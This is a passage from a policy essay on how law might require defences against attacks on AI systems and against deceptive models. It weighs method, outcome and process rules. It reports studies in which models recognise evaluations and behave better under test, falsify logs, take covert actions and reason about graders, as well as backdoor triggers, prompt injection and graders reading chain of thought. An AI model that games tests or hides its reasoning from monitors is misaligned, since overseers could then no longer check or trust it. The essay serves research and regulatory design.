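Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, also weakens tests of deception because it can change how the model behaves. This complicates the best-known attempt to train misconduct out of advanced models. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught OpenAI models to reason, before acting, about rules against covert actions such as withholding relevant information from a user. Covert actions became rarer in their tests, but some remained.

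Part of that improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported for Apollo that removing models' awareness of being evaluated increased covert behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. The tests therefore can't show how much of the fall would carry over to ordinary use.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied a stage of training meant only to make OpenAI's o3 model more capable. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. This happened before any safety training, so the anti-scheming method did not cause it. The model did not become much better at telling tests from real use when asked, which suggests that it had picked up a habit of mentioning tests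 rather than a new ability to recognize them.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya then compared the model at the end of that stage with the o3 that OpenAI released after its usual alignment training. They measured misconduct and "metagaming", their word for reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored. In a test where the model could falsify a log, misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7% and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. They say they cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. In another test, where a high score would lead to the model being restricted, misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8% and metagaming more than doubled.

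When newer models mention being tested less often, the drop is just as hard to interpret. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned a test of its alignment in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have suspected tests less often, or it may have suspected them as often but mentioned them less.

Models can also pick out tests when asked to. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models tested had some internal distinction between test prompts and prompts from real use.

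A model may recognise a test without exploiting it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of reasoning models in which saying that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. That finding is in tension with Apollo's result, and the effect probably varies with the model and the test. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation, an outcome that a certification scheme with only a pass or a fail could not record.

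### Evidence that training can remove a fault

One method goes after faults whose triggers nobody knows. In latent adversarial training, the attacker alters the model's activations instead of its input. In simplified notation, Sheshadri and colleagues solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big),\qquad \delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

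Here *f* turns the prompt *x* into activations, and *g* turns activations into an answer. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes the bad answer ỹ most likely, and training then makes the good answer *y* likely despite that change. The limit ε is a perturbation budget, which image classifiers have but text lacks. The developer has to know roughly what the bad behaviour looks like but doesn't need to know what triggers it, because the attack pushes the model directly towards the behaviour.

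Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors, each with a secret keyword. They trained the models without the keywords and then tested them with the keywords, using an automatic score that is higher for safer answers. For one backdoor, the score with the keyword was −10.1 before this training, −4.3 after ordinary training on pairs of good and bad answers, and 2.5 when they added the latent attacks. In another model, ordinary training embedded the backdoor more deeply.

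This is good evidence of removal, because the researchers could check with the real triggers. But some trace of the backdoors remained. The model that scored 2.5 with its keyword scored 4.0 without it, and another scored 0.0 with its keyword and 3.9 without it. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the method needed careful tuning. The researchers present it as a solution to the problem *Sleeper Agents* raised, but they did not test it on the models from that study. If a fault arose by accident, nobody would know the keyword needed to check the repair.

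*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence. The researchers had AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, invent and test training methods for ten faults in small open models, including deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Each agent tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers, who could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

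Chen and colleagues' checks for narrow repairs are more relevant here than their scores. For each of the ten faults, they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the leading method improved on the untrained model for all ten. The chosen methods also did better in almost every case in simulated conversations of up to five turns designed to provoke misconduct. The gains carried over when the methods were applied to models up to 4.7 times larger. When an agent optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which is the narrow learning that the coding agent illustrates.

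In separate runs on larger models, the researchers also rejected any method that increased evaluation awareness, but the main experiments had no such safeguard. None of the checks covered unusual triggers like the Python formatting, so they might all have missed a fault tied to one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks only approximate real use, and that they did not test whether the repairs last through further reinforcement learning. Their method also works only on faults that someone has already described well enough to measure.

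Some hidden triggers come from the training method, so developers can reduce them by changing it. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that a bad behaviour is expected, so that the behaviour is less likely to spread. Dubiński and colleagues found that this can leave odd triggers behind. A model trained under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" misbehaved when told to be direct and honest. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with a component that the developer removes before release, and reports substantially weaker triggers in three setups where inoculation prompting had created them.

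### What a duty to train away every fault would do

Suppose a law said that a provider "shall retrain the model to eliminate every fault identified in testing". This rule would help somewhat with jailbreaks and prompt injections, because developers can usually see whether an attack worked and criminals reuse old attacks. For deception and similar misconduct, a developer could comply by training the model on each failed test until it passed, which would reduce the number of visible failures but might not reduce the risk.

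The duty would also use up the tests needed to check whether training removed a fault or hid it. A test that reveals deception is valuable because the model has not trained on it, so a developer that turns every failure into training data, holding none back, has no unseen cases left to test with. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that if developers turn misconduct caught in real use into tests and then optimise against them, they may keep favouring models that misbehave only where monitoring is absent.

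Fixing one fault can make another worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines methods that train a model to respond in the same way across variations of a prompt. Two of the methods almost eliminated cheating on tasks. But across seven methods, training reduced sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in only 43 of 174 comparisons, and increased it in most of the others. A provider that fixes faults one at a time could therefore comply at each step and end up with a worse model. It would also have a reason to search less thoroughly, since each fault it found would create a new obligation.

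Other remedies are often better than retraining the faulty model. If a coding agent cheats because its training tasks contain loopholes, the developer can close the loopholes and train again from an earlier version. Golechha and colleagues ran the same training with the loopholes closed, and most of the models scored better on two of the tests of wider misconduct than the matching models that had learned to cheat. The developer could also have a separate program confirm that the work is finished, instead of relying on the agent's own report.

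A drafter can leave room for these remedies by requiring the provider to investigate the cause of a fault, reduce the risk and justify the chosen remedy. If the provider retrains the agent, the drafter could ask for evidence from situations unlike the training cases. Some drafters may also want to restrict training against the signals that monitors rely on. When deciding what the agent may do unsupervised, the provider should have to assume that a deceptive habit remains unless it can show that the habit is gone.

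## Choosing between naming a method, a result or a process

A regulator who accepts that adversarial training works on some systems can require the training by name (a method rule), require the resistance to attack that it is meant to produce (an outcome rule), or require developers to assess the threat and justify their defences (a process rule). Legal scholars have debated this choice for decades, mostly for factories, food and cars. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts the options by when the government intervenes in a firm's work. A process rule applies while the firm plans, a method rule while it acts, and an outcome rule once it has produced something to measure.

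Coglianese and Lazer's advice depends on how easily the regulator can measure results and how alike the firms are. If results are easy to measure, an outcome rule lets each firm choose the method that suits it best. If results are hard to measure but the firms are much alike, the regulator can work out once what they should all do and require that. If results are hard to measure and the firms differ, Coglianese and Lazer favour a process rule, because each firm knows its own operations better than the government does.

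Applied to AI, these conditions give different answers for different systems.

| System and threat | Are developers in similar positions? | Can a regulator measure the result? | Kind of rule favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detectors; filters for known illegal images | Largely | Yes, with altered files | Outcome or method |
| Email assistants and other agents facing prompt injection | No, because tools and permissions differ | Partly, for known attacks | Outcome for known attacks, process for the rest |
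| Models that may deceive their users | No, because the causes of deception differ | Poorly, if the model recognises tests | Process |

### What a named method offers

Records can show that a developer used a method even when nobody can measure what it achieved. An inspector can use the training code, data and computing logs to establish which attacks the developer generated and how many examples it trained on. Outsiders have begun to get this kind of access. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will use relevant training data and records of interventions in training to assess, among other things, OpenAI's claim that training gave its models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.

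Such records help a regulator only if the recorded step usually leads to the desired result. Inspectors can learn a lot from how a manufacturer welded a pressure vessel because engineers know which welds hold. Researchers have comparable evidence about adversarial training for an image classifier facing a well-defined attack. They have no such evidence for deception, where similar training can produce honest or evasive models. Records are therefore least informative about the faults that are hardest to measure, where a regulator would most like to rely on them.

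Requiring a named method also sets a minimum standard for all competitors. Without one, a developer that slows down for safety can lose customers to one that doesn't. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave this as a reason for common standards, after it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. But developers can satisfy a method rule with the weakest version of the method that its wording allows. On RobustBench, some adversarially trained models are less than half as robust as the leader. An outcome rule also sets a minimum standard, but the regulator chooses how robust a model must be.

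A rule that names a method would give small firms a clear instruction. At a workshop co-hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, one participant remarked that adding a machine-learning model to a product takes two lines of code, while defending it can take hundreds (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*). A company with three engineers may have nobody who can choose between defences, and a duty to take "appropriate" measures gives it little guidance.

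Guidance could give those engineers the same instruction without making it mandatory. The law could also treat firms that follow the guidance as compliant, much as aviation authorities accept certain industry standards. Many small firms buy their models, so a duty to do adversarial training would apply to firms that can't carry it out.

The economic argument concerns harm that falls on outsiders. Suppose the developer of an email assistant could prevent $4 million of harm a year by spending $1.5 million on adversarial training. The developer itself would suffer $0.5 million of that harm, through refunds and lost customers, and people whose messages leak would suffer the other $3.5 million. Left alone, the developer saves $1 million by skipping the training. In general, a rule is worth having when

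$$b < c < b + h$$

where *c* is the cost of the measure, *b* is the harm the developer avoids for itself and *h* is the harm it avoids for others. Musser and colleagues likewise say that industry may underinvest in security.

This is a strong argument for some binding rule, but not for a method rule in particular. An outcome rule, or liability for leaked messages, would put the same pressure on the developer. Under either, if removing the assistant's permission to send mail prevented the same harm for $200,000, the developer could do that and save the rest.

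### How a named method goes wrong

Defences against attack can fail within months of publication. Athalye and colleagues broke most of the new defences they re-examined in 2018, so a legislator who had written one of them into law would probably have picked one that failed. Adversarial training survived, which counts in its favour, but the version that survived was designed to resist small changes to pictures. A law requiring that version would do nothing about instructions planted in emails.

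Standards are easier to revise than statutes, but they can also be slow. The bodies writing standards for the EU AI Act missed their August 2025 deadline (Cofone 2026, *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, Just Security). A drafter can reduce the problem by naming the method in a schedule that the regulator may amend without new legislation, though keeping the schedule current takes staff and money.

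A rule that specifies all five of the developer's choices, from the attack to the desired response, is clear enough for an inspector to apply, but it goes out of date faster because developers will prepare for the named attack while criminals try others. Leaving those choices open makes the rule last longer, but it also requires less of developers.

Firms that see a rule only as a cost will do the minimum it requires, whatever kind of rule it is. Under an outcome rule, a firm that does the minimum has still reached the required result, provided the test is sound. Under a method rule, the firm will look for the cheapest training that counts, which may achieve nothing, as happened with one-step training on CIFAR-100 at the largest budget.

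Training can also take money and staff away from better measures. In the Gemini calendar test, a warning in the prompt worked far better than adversarial training. The warning costs almost nothing, so paying for training wouldn't stop a firm from adding it, but redesigning an agent's permissions or building a monitor takes engineers' time. A small firm that had to pay for training first might delay that work, while a large developer can afford both. This problem is therefore most serious for the small firms that a method rule was supposed to help.

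### Passwords and ciphers

Computer security offers one case in which a compulsory method failed and another in which it works. The failure is the rule, once almost universal in offices, that staff must change their passwords on a schedule, often every 90 days. The US Department of Defense's *Password Management Guideline* (1985) gave the reasoning as a formula:

$$P = \frac{L \times R}{S}$$

P is the chance that an attacker guesses a password while it is in use. L is the time the password stays in use, and halving it halves P. R is the number of guesses the attacker can make per unit of time, and S is the number of possible passwords.

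The formula assumes that every new password is random, but many people alter the old one. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, studied more than 7,700 accounts at the University of North Carolina whose owners had to replace expired passwords. An attacker who knew the old password and could test guesses offline would find 41% of the new ones within seconds. For 17% of accounts, about five guesses at the login page were enough.

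In 2017, NIST advised organisations not to require periodic password changes, and in 2025 it strengthened the wording from "should not" to "shall not". An organisation must still force a change when it has evidence that someone has obtained the password. The 2022 edition of the payment card industry's security standard still required a change every 90 days where a password was the only protection, unless the organisation continually assessed the account's security.

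Naming a method has worked well in cryptography. US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use algorithms approved by NIST. Before NIST adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001, it held an open competition in which cryptographers spent years attacking 15 candidates. A correct implementation of AES gives exactly one output for each input and key, so a laboratory can easily check a product by feeding in known inputs and comparing the results. NIST also publishes schedules that mark ageing algorithms as deprecated and later disallow them, so companies know years ahead when they must switch.

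A named method can stay on NIST's list of approved cryptography for years after experts have lost confidence in it, even though cryptography is a mathematical field that a whole profession watches. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US campaign group, used a purpose-built machine to find a key for DES, an older encryption standard, in 56 hours. NIST didn't withdraw DES until 2005. In 2006 it approved a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, and within about a year researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have built in a back door. NIST didn't advise against using it until 2013.

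Adversarial training for image classifiers has some of the features that make approved cryptographic algorithms work. Researchers share a standard battery of attacks, publish scores on a common leaderboard and try to break each other's defences. But no body decides which score is good enough or retires a method that has fallen behind. The safety margin is also far smaller. Attackers can fool even the best CIFAR-10 model fairly often, while the best published attacks on AES with 128-bit keys are only a few times faster than trying every key, which is far beyond any computer.

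For language models and agents, adversarial training looks more like the password rule. Both measures make sense against a simple attacker, and both can fail because of how people or models adapt to them. Office workers made the smallest change the system would accept. A model trained on a fixed set of attacks can likewise learn the narrowest behaviour that earns the reward and then fail against attacks that look different.

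The comparison with scheduled password changes understates the benefit of adversarial training. Most old attacks stopped working on the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5, a larger benefit than anyone has shown for changing passwords on a schedule, even if part of the improvement came from using a newer model. NIST's revision replaced scheduled password changes with changes required by evidence of compromise, and a rule on AI could similarly require a response when someone finds a serious new attack.

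### Outcome rules and the emissions test

Given these problems, many people would rather regulate the result. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) warned that the case for doing so rested largely on theory, because researchers had produced little evidence about how outcome-based rules work in practice.

The best-known failure of a rule that names a result involved Volkswagen. US rules limited the nitrogen oxides that a diesel car could emit and let the manufacturer choose the technology. Manufacturers demonstrated compliance in a laboratory, using a published driving cycle. Volkswagen's software detected the test from data such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and ran the full emission controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. The company put such software in about 11 million cars worldwide.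 Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions from cars on ordinary roads, and the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company in September 2015.

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, cite the emissions software, though they name Volvo by mistake. They take it as a sign that companies can generally outspend the officials who regulate them.

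An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote to detect emissions tests. Apollo Research says such recognition may explain part of the fall in o3's covert actions, from 13% to 0.4%, after anti-scheming training. So a developer could pass a test in good faith with a model that behaves worse in use.

A developer can also pass by luck, and improve its luck by trying again. Suppose a rule allows an attack success rate of at most 1%, measured on 100 attempts, and a model's true rate is 3%. The model passes if at most one attempt succeeds, and the chance of that is

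$$0.97^{100} + 100 \times 0.03 \times 0.97^{99} \approx 0.19$$

If the developer may run the test five times with fresh attacks and submit the best result, the chance of passing rises to 66%.

Some failures fall outside what a test measures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, and restored limited access. The model could have passed an outcome rule based on the older evaluations.

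Regulators may not agree on what to measure. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability thresholds, set partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, says OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from the company's internal code.

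The specifications behind an outcome rule can also go out of date. US law forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities between groups. Cofone notes that federal guidelines from 1978, written for paper-and-pencil aptitude tests, still supply the law's technical content. They set out how to measure pass rates and which differences count as a problem, but they fit machine-learning tools poorly.

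After Volkswagen's emissions cheating, EU regulators began requiring new car models to pass a test on public roads as well, starting in 2017. Driving conditions vary there, so software can't easily detect that the car is being tested. An AI regulator could similarly test systems with attacks the developer has never seen, in settings that resemble real use. With such tests, an outcome rule is the best of the three kinds of rule for well-defined attacks, because a developer that meets it has achieved the required result. Without them, the rule mainly rewards developers for preparing for the test.

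### Process rules and paperwork

A rule can still require a process when nobody knows the right method or can measure the result well. In safety-critical industries, that process usually produces a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. MITRE's *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (2023) recommends that any AI regulation require a similar document, an assurance case, before deployment. An assurance case consists of explicit claims, evidence for them, and an argument that the evidence is sufficient.

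The developer of the email assistant might claim, for example, that no planted instruction can make the assistant send a message without the user's approval. The evidence would be the permission settings and the results of attack tests. The developer would also have to explain why those tests cover the attacks that criminals are likely to try, and a weak case would lack a good explanation. The evidence could include adversarial training, but the developer would have to show what the training contributed.

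Some evidence suggests that process rules change what firms do. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) studied 14 US states that had made factories review their use of toxic chemicals and plan reductions. Across more than 31,000 plants, toxic releases fell further where these rules applied. Massachusetts required plants to write the plans but not to carry them out. But the plants also had to report their releases to a public register, so neighbours and officials could see whether releases had fallen. AI developers have no comparable duty to publish how often attacks on their systems succeed.

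Regulating a process can turn into checking paperwork, as it did in US aviation. Clark and Hadfield describe how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let manufacturers' own staff do much of the work of certifying aircraft. A government inquiry in 2015 found that the FAA's oversight concentrated on checklists and minor paperwork errors instead of the systems most critical to safety. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people working on the agency's behalf but reviewed the work of only nine of them in a year. Clark and Hadfield attribute the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, to this failure of regulation.

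AI developers have started to adopt such processes voluntarily. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. The company had earlier called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. For now, OpenAI sets the questions, judges the answers and decides whether to proceed, subject to oversight by a committee of its foundation's board.

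This arrangement worries Cofone. When a law sets a general requirement and nobody has specified what satisfies it, the provider documents its own interpretation. Courts and regulators consult that document because they have nothing else, and the provider's interpretation gradually becomes the meaning of the law. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. According to Cofone, there was no published standard for error rates or human review that might have forced an earlier correction.

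Cofone proposes a criterion for any AI rule: whether a regulator can use it to judge compliance "against something other than the provider's own choices". All three kinds of rule can fail this criterion. A method rule fails if the provider picks the attack and the budget, an outcome rule if the provider picks the test, and a process rule if the provider decides which risks are acceptable. In each case, the solution is for someone else to set the parts that determine whether the rule requires anything.

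That someone might not be a public body. Tech Policy Press' *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid* describes how industry best practices become de facto standards without a legal mandate. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form their own standards body by early 2027. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's hope that international standards will define "high-quality evidence" and set baselines for safeguards. These companies know more about the subject than most governments, and shared definitions would be better than each company using its own. But a standard the three wrote for themselves would still fail Cofone's test.

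### Who should run the tests

Clark and Hadfield propose a market for regulation. The government would set the outcomes and license private regulators, and companies would have to buy regulation from one of them. The regulators would work out the methods and compete on cost and efficiency. A regulator could lose its licence if its clients missed the government's targets.

Clark and Hadfield illustrate the scheme with adversarial attacks on commercial drones. A government agency might limit how often attacks succeed in use. A drone company's chosen regulator could then help it with adversarial training, run formal verification on the resulting model, and test it against kinds of attack that the regulator keeps secret. They note that adversarial training is expensive and can make drones worse at their jobs, so regulators would have a reason to find cheaper and less damaging versions. The government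 would never name the method, but a firm's regulator could require it and drop the requirement when something better appeared.

This arrangement answers the objection that legal texts go out of date, but it depends entirely on how the government measures success. A company may never learn that an attack on one of its drones succeeded, and Musser and colleagues warn that organisations often lack the skill, and perhaps the incentive, to detect and disclose attacks on AI. So a regulator whose clients overlook attacks would look better than one whose clients report them.

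Competition can also lower standards. Clark and Hadfield discuss the credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated and gave top ratings to securities that collapsed in 2008. Their more hopeful example is a programme in which private auditors inspect makers of medical devices on behalf of five countries. Participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 by August 2018. That growth shows manufacturers like dealing with one auditor, but Clark and Hadfield say it is too early to judge how well the programme works.

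They also admit that a market for regulators is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a type of AI. The scheme therefore suits drones and fraud detectors better than the largest language models.

The CSET workshop report proposes a more modest role for government, recommending that policymakers "move beyond standards-writing" and provide test beds or make it possible to audit models. Musser and colleagues argue that machine learning is too broad for a general standard to tell an engineer how to verify that a particular model is secure. They point to the Face Recognition Vendor Test, a voluntary US government programme that developers can use to look for bias in their systems. They also suggest building audit tools for a few high-risk uses.

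The workshop's participants did not think they knew enough to call for comprehensive legislation, and according to the report, it is unclear how far a general defence against several kinds of attack is possible. Both points weigh against naming one defence in law. A test bed is useful whether a rule names a method, a result or a process. It can show whether a named method still works, measure whether a required result has been achieved, and give an assessor evidence to compare with the developer's own safety case. Developers will train against any test they can study, so the operator has to withhold some attacks and keep adding new ones.

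### Forbidding a training practice

A rule can also name a training practice to forbid it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, contains such a restriction. Many current models write out their reasoning (chain of thought) before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of misconduct. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, the automated graders that score a model's work during reinforcement learning should not see this reasoning.

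The purpose is to keep the reasoning informative. Suppose a coding agent writes that it will fake a test result, and a grader that reads this gives it a low score. The agent may learn to stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat without writing down the plan, leaving the monitor nothing to find. The guidelines limit what the grader may look at, but developers are still free to train against misconduct itself and are told to penalise models that exploit their test environments.

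This kind of restriction avoids some problems with method requirements. The drafter only needs to know that one way of training a model does damage, not which way is best, and developers can still try everything else. Because a grader either received the reasoning or didn't, the wording can also be precise without specifying an attack or a budget.

Even so, a developer can break the restriction by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* recounts that graders received the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models. OpenAI investigated whether this had made the models harder to monitor and offered evidence that it had not. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. A law would have to specify the consequences of such a mistake, because a developer that fears a heavy penalty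 may prefer not to look for mistakes.

Following the restriction doesn't guarantee honest reasoning either, since ordinary alignment training may also change what a model writes down without changing its motives. A broader ban on training against monitors might also block useful training, because Cundy and Gleave made models honest under some settings by training them against a lie detector.

An outcome rule could replace the restriction if someone could measure how well monitors detect misconduct from a model's reasoning. OpenAI has published test data and code so that other developers can measure this and report comparable results, although some of its evaluations use private or restricted data. Until outsiders can rely on such measurements, the restriction protects against a decline in detection that the tests might miss.

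The history of computer security suggests that restrictions often age better than requirements. The ban on DES still makes sense because computers have only become faster at breaking it. But some restrictions have aged very badly. In the 1990s the United States limited the strength of encryption that companies could export, and many websites supported the weak versions long after the limits ended. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force connections to those sites to use the weak encryption.

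A ban on a broken method stays useful because the method stays broken. The export limits restricted a good method for policy reasons, and the harm continued after those reasons no longer applied. OpenAI's restriction falls between these cases. It makes sense as long as models reason in text that people can read and grading that text risks making it unreliable. It would serve no purpose if developers switched to models that reason in unreadable numbers, and it would keep developers from using a safe way to grade reasoning if someone found one. OpenAI expects its guidelines to change.

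A legal version would therefore need a review date, but naming a training practice is easier to justify here than in most requirements. This case nearly meets Coglianese and Lazer's conditions for a method rule, because a few developers train their largest models in broadly similar ways and nobody can yet reliably measure whether a model's written reasoning is honest.

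## Writing the requirement

A drafter can test a requirement before adopting it by working out what it would make particular companies do. Two invented systems illustrate this. In the first, a car-parts supplier has trained a traffic-sign recogniser, which identifies signs in camera images and sends the results to the car. The supplier owns the model and can retrain it at any time.

A software firm sells a customer-service assistant to shops. The assistant can look up orders and pay refunds of up to €200 without staff approval. It runs on a large language model that another company, the model developer, offers over the internet. A furniture shop uses the assistant, which makes the shop its deployer. Neither the shop nor the software firm can change the model's weights.

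### Six steps before the final wording

The drafter starts with the harm and the attacker. The recogniser's worst failure is a car driving through a stop sign because somebody has put stickers on the sign. This attacker can reach the sign and buy a car to practise on, but can't touch the camera or its software. With the assistant, the harm is paying a refund the shop doesn't owe, or revealing another customer's address. The attacker types into the chat, or hides an instruction in a product review that the assistant reads. CEN-CENELEC's draft definition of an adversarial example requires a small change to the input. A clause that borrowed this definition might miss both attacks, because a sticker can cover a tenth of a sign and a hidden instruction adds a whole sentence.

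The drafter also has to say what counts as one failure, and the clause should count failed approaches to a sign rather than misread pictures. At 50 km/h, a car takes about 2.5 seconds to get from 40 metres to 5 metres from a sign, and a camera taking 30 pictures a second captures about 75 in that time. One misread picture does no harm if the recogniser still reports a stop sign. But the same sticker appears in all 75, so the errors tend to occur together, and the number of cars that would miss the sign can't be calculated from an error rate per picture.

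Next the drafter asks who can reduce the harm. For false refunds, a rough estimate of the yearly loss is

$$\text{loss} = n \times s \times m$$

where *n* is the number of attacks in a year, *s* is the share that succeed and *m* is the largest refund the assistant can pay. With 500 attacks, a 1% success rate and a €200 ceiling, the shop loses €1,000. If the model developer's retraining cut the success rate to 0.1%, the loss would fall to €100. The shop could get the same reduction by lowering the ceiling to €20, although its staff would then have to approve more refunds by hand.

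A lower ceiling does not stop the assistant from leaking addresses. The software firm can prevent most of those leaks by giving the assistant access only to the logged-in customer's orders. ETSI's baseline standard already has a similar requirement that developers and operators "shall" grant an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to work.

The third step is to choose the kind of rule. If a tester can reproduce the attack and measure the harm, the drafter can require a specific result. Otherwise, a process rule is usually better.

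Scope and exceptions come fourth. Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act probably covers neither system, though a European drafter might assume it covers both. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, only a few of the Act's articles apply to products under Section B of Annex I, and the same site's *Annex I* includes the EU's vehicle-approval regulations. A duty on the recogniser would therefore belong in vehicle rules. An ordinary shop's assistant is not among the Act's high-risk uses.

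An exception should depend on something an inspector can check, such as "no person outside the provider's organisation can supply or alter an input". The EU AI Act's phrase "where appropriate" is much harder to check, and the law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the Act does little to indicate what may be appropriate. Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* that without technical requirements, providers have to devise their own strategy and then justify it.

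The fifth step is to state what evidence is required, who produces it and when. The evidence should include performance without an attack, because a clause that limited only failures under attack could make roads more dangerous. Suppose adversarial training cut misreadings of stickered road signs by 60 percentage points but raised misreadings of ordinary signs by 0.1 points. If all misreadings did equal harm, the training would reduce total harm only if attackers had altered more than about one sign in 600. If a misreading under attack did ten times as much harm, the threshold would be about one in 6,000, and attackers would still have to alter a great many signs to reach it.

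Finally, the drafter should require the provider to retest the system when it changes, and the regulator to decide by a fixed date whether to keep the clause. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version and repeating the security tests. The clause should also set a retesting interval in months, because ETSI's guide uses "regularly" for anything from continuous to annual checks, depending on the risk, and a provider could use the word to justify infrequent tests. Two years would be a reasonable period before the regulator's first review, because attacks on language models change quickly.

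### Five sample clauses

These clauses are illustrations and do not come from any law or standard. In each, "provider" means the company that sells the system under its own name, so it covers the car-parts supplier and the software firm.

1. Illustration, bare duty: "The provider shall train the model on adversarial examples before placing the system on the market."
2. Illustration, qualified duty: "Where appropriate, the provider shall train the model on adversarial examples before placing the system on the market."
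3. Illustration, evaluation duty: "At least every six months, and after any security incident, the provider shall evaluate whether the system needs adversarial training or other measures against attack. It shall record its reasons and implement the measures it finds necessary."
4. Illustration, attack limit: "Under adaptive attack as described in Schedule 1, the system's attack success rate shall not exceed the limit in that Schedule. An independent tester shall confirm this before the provider places the system on the market."
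5. Illustration, attack limit with a list: "The provider shall meet the attack limit. For each measure in Schedule 2, it shall also either apply the measure or record why it has not and what it has done instead."

Schedule 1 would differ between the two systems. For the recogniser, the attacker might have a copy of the model and put stickers over up to 10% of a sign, and the recogniser could misread the sign on at most 2% of approaches. The schedule would also cap misreadings of ordinary signs. For the assistant, the attacker might control the chat and one document that the assistant reads, and at most 0.5% of attempts could produce a false refund or a leaked address. The assistant would also have to complete 97% of legitimate requests. These figures are placeholders, and a regulator would need tests of existing products before setting real ones.

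Schedule 2 might list adversarial training, input and output filters, checks against a second source, and human approval for costly actions. The recogniser could compare its reading with a digital map, and the assistant's refund tool could check that the customer had returned the goods.

The evaluation duty resembles HITRUST's requirement. The list works somewhat like Principle 3 of the draft standard prEN 18282, but its exception is wider.

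| Clause | What the recogniser's supplier must do | What each party to the assistant must do | What it misses | How to comply without a gain in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare duty | Train on altered pictures of its own choosing | The software firm must train a model it can't change; the developer and shop have no duty | Whether the training worked, and every other defence | Train once against a weak attack |
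| Qualified duty | Train, or argue that attacks on signs are too rare | The software firm argues that training is not appropriate; the others have no duty | What "appropriate" means | Write a memo explaining why training is inappropriate |
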